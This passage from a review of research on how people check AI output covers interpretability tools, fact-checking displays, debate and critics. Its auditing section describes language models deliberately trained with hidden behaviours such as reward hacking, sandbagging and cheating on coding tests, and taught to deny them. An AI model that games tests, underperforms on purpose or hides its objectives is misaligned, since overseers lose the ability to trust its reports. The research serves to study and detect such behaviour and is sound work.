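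In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for dog-breed models and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each one for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the pictures' backgrounds. With the third kind, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the flawed model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. They were firmer in rejecting a model trained on wrong labels, mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Everyone saw a map, so the study can't show how much the maps helped.

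The 2022 study filled that gap with a group that saw no explanations. It also tested whether people need to know what they are looking for. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and left the others to find out for themselves. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale:

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
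|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the flawed model, since a rating of 3 is only neutral. But heat maps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's rating without lowering the sound one's, which suggests that they helped people somewhat to tell the models apart. The training images lowered both ratings equally, so they seem to have only made people warier.

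Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the flawed model below the midpoint. Concept scores measure how much a model's output depends on an idea that the user names, such as stripes, so users have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it.

Heat maps have a similar limitation. If a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a map can highlight the tag only on images that have one, so an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at the right images. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, and the method that best revealed the real shortcut was among the worst for these false alarms.

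### Experts with interpretability tools

Most of the people in these experiments were not specialists, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each had a model that predicted income from census data and one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to the predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

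The data scientists found only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of doubt counted as finding one. That average overstates how well they did, because most of the successes came from two questions that readily raised doubt, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The other four problems were defects in the data, which the participants noticed in only 11 of 44 chances.

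For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the chart of income against age had a sharp spike at that age. Seven of the 11 participants saw nothing wrong. One wrote that 38 seemed to have the most positive influence, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

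The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, so they were paying some attention to the charts. But both groups were equally confident that the explanations were reasonable and equally willing to release the model. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards releasing it.

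Neither study had a group without a tool, so the low scores could simply mean that the problems were hard. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners, who answered five multiple-choice questions about similar data:

| Tool | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 59% |
| Static charts (two tools) | 4–5 minutes | 42–44% |
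| Interactive dashboards (two tools) | 3–5 minutes | 41–42% |

People with tools were more confident in their answers but less accurate than people without one, who read more documentation and wrote more of their own code. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so people with tools did barely better than the 40% they could expect from guessing.

There are two reasons to doubt that the tools do this much harm in ordinary work. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong option to look like the obvious reading of the chart, which would mainly mislead people who had the chart in front of them. The group without a tool could also open hints, some of which contained the same kind of chart, and they used about twice as many hints as people with static charts. But the hints can't explain the whole gap, because people with dashboards used at least as many as the group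 without a tool and still did worse. The most likely explanation is that people learned things by working through the data themselves that they could skip when they had a finished chart.

### Auditing language models

The flaws that worry language model developers are harder to see than a spike in a chart. A model might flatter its users, or favour one country's interests whenever politics comes up. In an auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour like these, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

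*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises with human investigators. In the first, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. In the second, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators could not identify deliberately underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone. The first result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but not how much any one tool contributed. Human exercises are also hard to repeat, because investigators who have learned the answer can't try again.

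Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to admit to these when asked. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool:

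| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with a helper that writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's reply, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

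The best tools improved what the agent found, and the benchmark scores those discoveries rather than confidence. But the improvement depended on the helper. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the first three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text technique, the agent never tried it.

Other tools did harm by giving the agent false leads. The models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones. In other cases the evidence was good but the agent missed its meaning. One tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue, because the model cheated by writing programs that worked only on the test cases, but the agent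 responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can find the right evidence without improving the investigation, just as the heat maps of backgrounds did not always lead people to reject a model. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, and the researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

The gains depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate. Nobody knows which of these a real model with a hidden flaw would resemble, so a tool that works on the easier models could give a developer false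 confidence.

The scoring also does not penalise false accusations. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent lost no points for its nine other guesses. An auditor of a real model must also be able to recognise when nothing is wrong with it, and measuring that would require models with no planted behaviour, like the sound models in the image experiments.

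## What to show a person who reviews AI output

Someone who reviews AI outputs one by one may have only a minute for each, whereas an auditor may have days to look for a hidden flaw. To help the reviewer, a designer can show any combination of search results, quotations from sources, the AI's reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, and arguments for the opposite verdict. Coding agents' approval prompts show almost none of these, while a fact-checking assistant may show them all at once.

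An experiment that compares a full explanation with no explanation can't show which part helped and which did harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, therefore showed different people different parts of one fact-checking assistant's output.

### Which cases people should review

The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from real conversations and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the truth. Their AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

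The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, who could search the web themselves, were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote among several workers. Letting people decide every case would therefore have lowered accuracy.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The 280 sentences make up 15% of the set but contain about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. A reviewer who sees only these sentences finds an error in two out of five, compared with one in eight for a reviewer who sees the whole set.

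The other 125 or so errors are in sentences that no person would see, so routing by confidence cannot catch an AI's confident mistakes. The slower tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues tested can catch some of these, because a person answers every case. Routing also works only if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident, as it was here. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly, but routing at other thresholds below about 74% also beat the AI alone.

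### Ten versions of one screen

Jain and colleagues then gave low-confidence sentences to ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results plus the quotations the AI had selected. Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the last saw a debate.

Only the quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). A chart caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% matches both the statistical appendix and the separate results for right and wrong AI verdicts. The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as the AI, whether or not they saw the AI's verdict. d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are calculated from those rates.

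| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 39% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The quotations increased people's agreement with right verdicts by eight points but not their agreement with wrong ones. Adding the reasoning and verdict increased agreement with right and wrong verdicts alike by about 15 points compared with no help, so the fuller display persuaded people in the same way as the explanations in Xu and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment. People still relied on the assistant too much even though everyone who used it had read warnings that it could be wrong, and a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work did not remove the overreliance.

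Overreliance was statistically significant when people saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence score. People who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, also did somewhat worse on the AI's errors than people with no help, but those differences could be due to chance.

Quotations can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right passage but misread it. A person who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. Search results without quotations barely changed accuracy (68.7%), perhaps because people could already search for themselves. They seem to have lacked help picking out the relevant lines. The quotations slowed people down, as did every other form of help.

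This result is promising but not secure. Jain and colleagues compared each of nine displays with no help, and a p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. People who saw the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who saw the debate or the verdict with its confidence score, but they were not significantly more accurate than those who saw any other display.

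The rates in the table also show why a designer should choose the display and the routing together. If those rates held at other levels of AI accuracy, people would do better with the fuller display than with the quotations whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident. People would score about 83% there with the fuller display and 78% with the quotations, so a test using those sentences would favour showing the verdict. But the AI alone would do better than either group, so a reviewer is least useful on those sentences.

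### Practice and the 91.3% figure

For their main result, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and again took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Combining them with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated the low-confidence sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone.

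Practice may explain some of the two-point gain over unaided people. Their ratings came from the first round of the study, whereas the new round was open to people who had done the task in earlier rounds.

A later round suggests that it does. By then, unaided people were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, about as often as people with quotations had been before. Sending those sentences to unaided people now gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% when people also saw the quotations. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

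The people who kept returning may have been more able or motivated to begin with, so practice is not the only possible explanation. Either way, the benefit of routing lasted, unlike that of the display. A company that employs full-time reviewers should test its screens on experienced reviewers, since results from newcomers may not apply to them.

### Sources or a quick explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with an early version of ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to check 20 claims each, half of them true, from a game in which players write statements to fool each other. Each of the five groups of 16 people saw a different display. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table again shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates.

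| Display | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

Overall accuracy was about the same with the paragraphs (73%) as with the explanation (74%), but people needed two and a half minutes per claim to read the paragraphs and only one minute to read the explanation. The time saved is a serious argument for explanations when a reviewer has a long queue of low-stakes items. However, people caught only 35% of ChatGPT's errors with the explanation, compared with 54% with the paragraphs.

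When people saw both the explanation and the source paragraphs, they caught only 43% of the errors and took slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone. Si and colleagues found no significant difference between the two displays, and groups of 16 are too small to rank them. But the figures give no reason to think that adding the sources is enough to protect people from a wrong explanation.

Unselected text helped people in this experiment, but search results did not help DeepMind's raters. This is probably because people here who saw only the claim were mostly guessing, while DeepMind's unaided raters could look things up.

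### Laying out the reasoning

If a screen does show the AI's reasoning, the designer still has to decide how to arrange it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 students solutions by GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. Each student saw six formats:

- a direct answer;
- plain step-by-step reasoning;
- several separate solutions and the answer most of them reached;
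- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller questions;
- a general template applied to the problem.

The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions and asked the students which step, if any, was wrong. Afterwards the students chose the format they found most helpful overall.

Lim and colleagues conclude that students' preferences did not match their performance. The plan format was the most popular, yet students wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound solutions in that format, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. Both percentages come from small counts. In the table, "flagged" includes students who said they could not tell whether there was an error, and the column for errors located covers only students who named a step. The second-to-last column adds the sound solutions that students did not flag to the planted errors that they flagged.

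| Format | Sound solutions flagged | Planted errors flagged | Errors located | Correct judgements | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 46 of 50 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 46 of 50 | 11 |
| Several solutions | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 134 of 150 | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 44 of 50 | 13 |
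| Smaller questions | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 43 of 50 | 11 |
| Template | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 45 of 50 | 7 |

The difference between 7.7% and 19.2% is two students versus five, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.42). Students noticed more than 90% of the planted errors in every format. If they had only had to accept or reject each solution, they would have judged 46 out of 50 correctly with plain steps and 44 with the plan.

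The difference in locating errors is more convincing. Students who named a step found the right one 21 times out of 22 with plain steps but only 12 times out of 21 with the plan (p ≈ 0.004). This result still calls for some caution because it is one of 15 possible comparisons between formats. The difference matters most to reviewers who have to correct an output or explain why they are sending it back, since they need to know where it went wrong.

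Students' preferences were also a better guide than the conclusion suggests. The plan beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. Plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect, and students rated them highest for ease of understanding and willingness to rely on the reasoning. The smaller questions got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, and students did locate 19 out of 21 in that format. The clearest mismatch is that the plan got the most votes for helping students judge whether the reasoning was reliable, but those who named a step in that format were wrong nearly half the time.

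### Arguments on both sides

A screen can also show the arguments for and against a verdict. This is a simple form of debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that it is easier to expose a falsehood than to defend one.

In the DeepMind study, people in the debate group saw two full outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. They were about as accurate as unaided people whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as the next longest display.

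Two-sided displays did better in other experiments. Palod and colleagues reported better accuracy with a two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, although a plain reasoning trace did equally well. Two further studies compared a debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had each person judge one claim about a little-known development in science or technology.

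| Study | Display | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that a single adviser can persuade people even when it is wrong. When the adviser argued against a person's first answer, people switched to its side 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. After hearing one adviser, people had a Brier score of 0.335 (lower is better), which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying "50%" every time. After a debate, the score was 0.231, only a little better than 0.25.

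Carro and colleagues' result is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did afterwards. With two options to choose from, 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, or than the 39 out of 80 in the group with one adviser. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, which left it more room to improve.

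Several differences could explain why debate did better in these studies than at DeepMind. One is that both studies compared debate with a misleading adviser and with people's own first answers, whereas DeepMind compared it with people who had researched the question online, whose answers are harder to improve on than first guesses.

The studies also differed in what information people had. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources, which the judges learned about only through the debate. In earlier experiments with a reading test, debate helped people who could not see the passage, and the advantage weakened when they could. DeepMind's raters could look up whatever they liked, so they had less to learn from a debate.

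The debaters may also have known too little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI models as judges of answers to programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree. Adding the critic clearly helped the judge in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

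In the DeepMind study, the AI was right on 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences and unaided people on 67.3%, so the debaters were less reliable than their judges. Elasky and colleagues warn that their rule does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, and five pairings of AI models are weak evidence about people. Still, these findings suggest that routing and debate may not work well together, because routing sends people the cases where the AI is least able to help.

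Debate length and training are other possible explanations. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words per turn, and DeepMind's assistant had no training in arguing for both sides. A new experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving people short debates on the same sentences, with and without access to a search engine.

Two-sided displays may also just make people more cautious, as may have happened in Palod and colleagues' study. In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing arguments for both sides instead of a one-sided explanation raised the share of ChatGPT's errors that people caught from 35% to 56%, but lowered their accuracy when ChatGPT was right from 87% to 73%. People were barely better at telling its correct answers from its errors (d′ rose from 0.74 to 0.76) and had only become less inclined to accept its answers. One reason is that the model could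 argue well for false claims. It supported a false statement about a baseball manager's record by inventing his place in the all-time rankings.

### AI critics

A single critique, which points out possible faults in an output, is a shorter alternative to a debate. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave their AI judges most of the benefit of a full debate, and that the later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

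The best-known critic for human reviewers is OpenAI's CriticGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a GPT-4 model to review code:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and writes a description of it.
2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code and rates them, noting which ones caught the bug and which ones invented problems.
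3. OpenAI uses the ratings to train a reward model and then the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

This is still training on human approval, but the inserted bug gives the rater something definite to check. Without the altered code, raters agreed less often and the resulting critics were much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering its draft.

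A critic that lists more problems will catch more real bugs and also invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of

reward score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ favours longer lists. Its effect resembles moving a reviewer's threshold towards rejection. The researchers say they don't know which setting would help reviewers most.

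They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down as severely only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some of the gap therefore reflects the critic's ability to pick out answers worth re-examining, which is useful in itself. Some may reflect persuasion, since the second raters had read the critique and there were no planted errors to check their judgments against.

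A critique is a one-sided explanation that argues against the output. If reviewers accept critiques too readily, they will reject more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones. The main tests of CriticGPT could not detect this, because they used code with known bugs and scored the written reviews instead of decisions to accept or reject the code.

AI reviewers do make mistakes about correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested two models on 492 pieces of AI-written code and found that GPT-4o correctly judged whether the code was right or wrong only 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 63.9%. Current models program far better than those two, but the code people ask them to review has also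 become longer and harder to check.

Critiques could also discourage reviewers from checking for themselves. In the two pairings where debate did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that the AI judges verified answers much less often once a critic had given its opinion. Nobody knows whether people would react the same way, but designers can reduce the danger by asking critics for claims that are quick to test. If a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the reviewer can run the program on that input to check.

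## Getting people to check before they accept

A review screen does little for someone who accepts the AI's answer without reading the rest. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. If so, overreliance is often a choice rather than a fixed flaw in human thinking, and designers can reduce it by making checks easier or mistakes more consequential.

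### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos and colleagues give their account in words, but it amounts to a simple inequality. Checking is worthwhile if

w × s × G > C

Here w is the chance that the AI is wrong, s is the chance that a check would turn a wrong answer into a right one, G is what the person gains by being right, and C is the effort that checking takes.

In one of their experiments, people looked for the exit of a large maze with the help of a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. They earned a bonus of either 50 cents or 1 cent per right answer, on top of basic pay of about 20 cents a minute. If checking always leads to the right answer, a check is worth an average of 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 cents with the larger bonus, so someone who values their time at the basic rate should check only if it takes less than about 38 seconds. With the smaller bonus, the limit is under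 one second.

The inequality also shows why people check good systems less. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, the 50-cent bonus would justify just three seconds of checking. G is the gain to the person checking, so a reviewer may have little reason to look for even a serious mistake if it harms only a customer.

The experiments, with 731 people in all, mostly fit this account. The AI suggested one of four exits from a maze, and some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit, and were more accurate overall. On small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the route made no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit on medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

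The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, but drawing the route had an estimated effect more than twice as large. Payment was only a partial remedy in the DeepMind fact-checking study and in the experiments on saying "I don't know".

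People seemed to value explanations that saved them effort. In the last experiment, participants chose between a higher reward without an explanation and a lower reward with one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for written directions. In this case, the explanations people preferred were also the ones that helped them catch mistakes.

### Answers that are easy to verify

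Mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see a line crossing a wall. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why the explanations worked. They think an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

Good explanations have been compared to solutions of hard computational problems, which can take a very long time to find but little time to check. A quotation from a trusted source can similarly make the answer to a factual question easy to check. Highlighting the words that led an AI to judge a product review fake or genuine doesn't make that judgement easy to check, because the reader still has to decide whether the review is fake.

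Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They also did so in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three they did so even when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available, and some of those judgements could have gone either way. An explanation can also let a person confirm an answer without letting them rule it out. In a maze, a valid route proves that an exit is reachable, but if the route crosses a wall, another route might still reach the exit. The person then has to solve the maze anyway, so catching a mistake takes more effort.

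### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision, such as the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that some doctors use. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them:

- people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer;
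- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The comparison groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one case with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The table covers the first part of the task, finding the ingredient:

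| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people who had no AI. The steps helped people when the AI was wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing steps therefore seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. They would be most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

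The three steps did not differ significantly. The most common is making people answer first, and evidence for it from other studies is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, but Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Across all participants, average trust was only slightly lower with forcing steps (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5), and so was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78). Neither difference was significant. The trade-off was clearer among the half of participants with a higher "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. The other half liked both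 kinds of design about equally.

The people who liked the forcing steps less are also supposed to have benefited more from them. On the full task, including the replacement, their accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose from 2% to 11%, while the other half's rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. But on finding the ingredient, the two halves improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence that forcing steps widen the gap between people is weak. The evidence about ratings is more worrying, because a designer who tunes a tool by how much users trust it would tend to remove the steps for people who demonstrably benefit from them.

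Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only where they are likely to change the decision. This would also limit the time these steps waste when the AI is correct.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show people where checking is most likely to be worthwhile. Suppose the maze AI's 25% error rate is an average of 5% on half the mazes and 45% on the other half. With the 50-cent bonus, a check is worth about 8 seconds of a person's time on the first half and 68 seconds on the second. People can't tell which mazes are worth the extra minute if they have no score, or if the score is always near 99%.

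Bansal and colleagues found that people did about as well with just the AI's answer and confidence score as when they also had an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Marusich and colleagues in which information about uncertainty improved decisions compared with the prediction alone. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a confidence score did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Showing DeepMind's fact-checkers the verdict with its confidence score led to overreliance.

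Chatbots can also express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure". *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, some versions of worded uncertainty and of highlighting doubtful passages helped people rely on the right answers, while others did not. Like a numerical confidence rating, worded doubt helps only if the chatbot sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

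### The paradox that did not last

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence scores directly with written explanations. The title refers to explanations that make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw an explanation, accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

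Two larger studies showed each display to a separate group of 20 people. One used the visual puzzles and the other used law-school admission questions. Each person had ten problems, and the AI was right on six. Some groups saw the probability the AI assigned to every possible answer, which is a fuller version of a confidence score.

| Display | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: trust (1 to 5) | Law questions: accuracy | Law questions: trust (1 to 5) |
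|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | not asked | 48.5% | not asked |
| Probabilities | 60.5% | 4.54 | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| Language model's explanation | 57.0% | 3.95 | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Heat map | 55.0% | 3.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Expert's explanation | not tested | not tested | 55.5% | 3.80 |

In the paper's best-known result, people who saw the explanation solved 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues reported that recovery from the AI's errors differed significantly between displays (p < .001).

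That test is doubtful because the paper reported the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, and the comparison included people who had no AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a revised version of the paper, reports p = .055 for recovery across the four AI displays. It no longer presents a general paradox and concludes that no single strategy works for every task.

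The new p-value is for a test of whether any of the four displays differed. That test does not compare explanations with probabilities directly, so it does not show that the two worked equally well. The percentages correspond to 13 and 30 right answers out of 80, a gap that would be clear (p ≈ 0.002) if all 80 judgements in each group were independent. But each group's judgements came from only 20 people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The difference may well exist, but a much larger experiment would be needed to confirm it.

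Even then, it would not necessarily show that the explanation misled people. Unaided people solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so someone could reject the AI's answer and still fail to find the right one. The list of probabilities also showed the AI's second choice, which a person who doubted the first could pick instead, whereas the explanation offered no alternative.

On the law questions, the language model's explanation was the best display. With it, people followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of errors, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits verbal problems better than visual ones. Showing probabilities helped little because the model usually assigned a high probability to its answer, whether or not it was right.

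These results also give some reason to doubt the first version's claim that trust and similar ratings are poor predictors of performance. In both tasks, the display that produced the highest accuracy also had the highest average ratings for trust, clarity and understanding. The differences in trust were not significant, so this is weak evidence that ratings predict performance.

### Sources and contradictions

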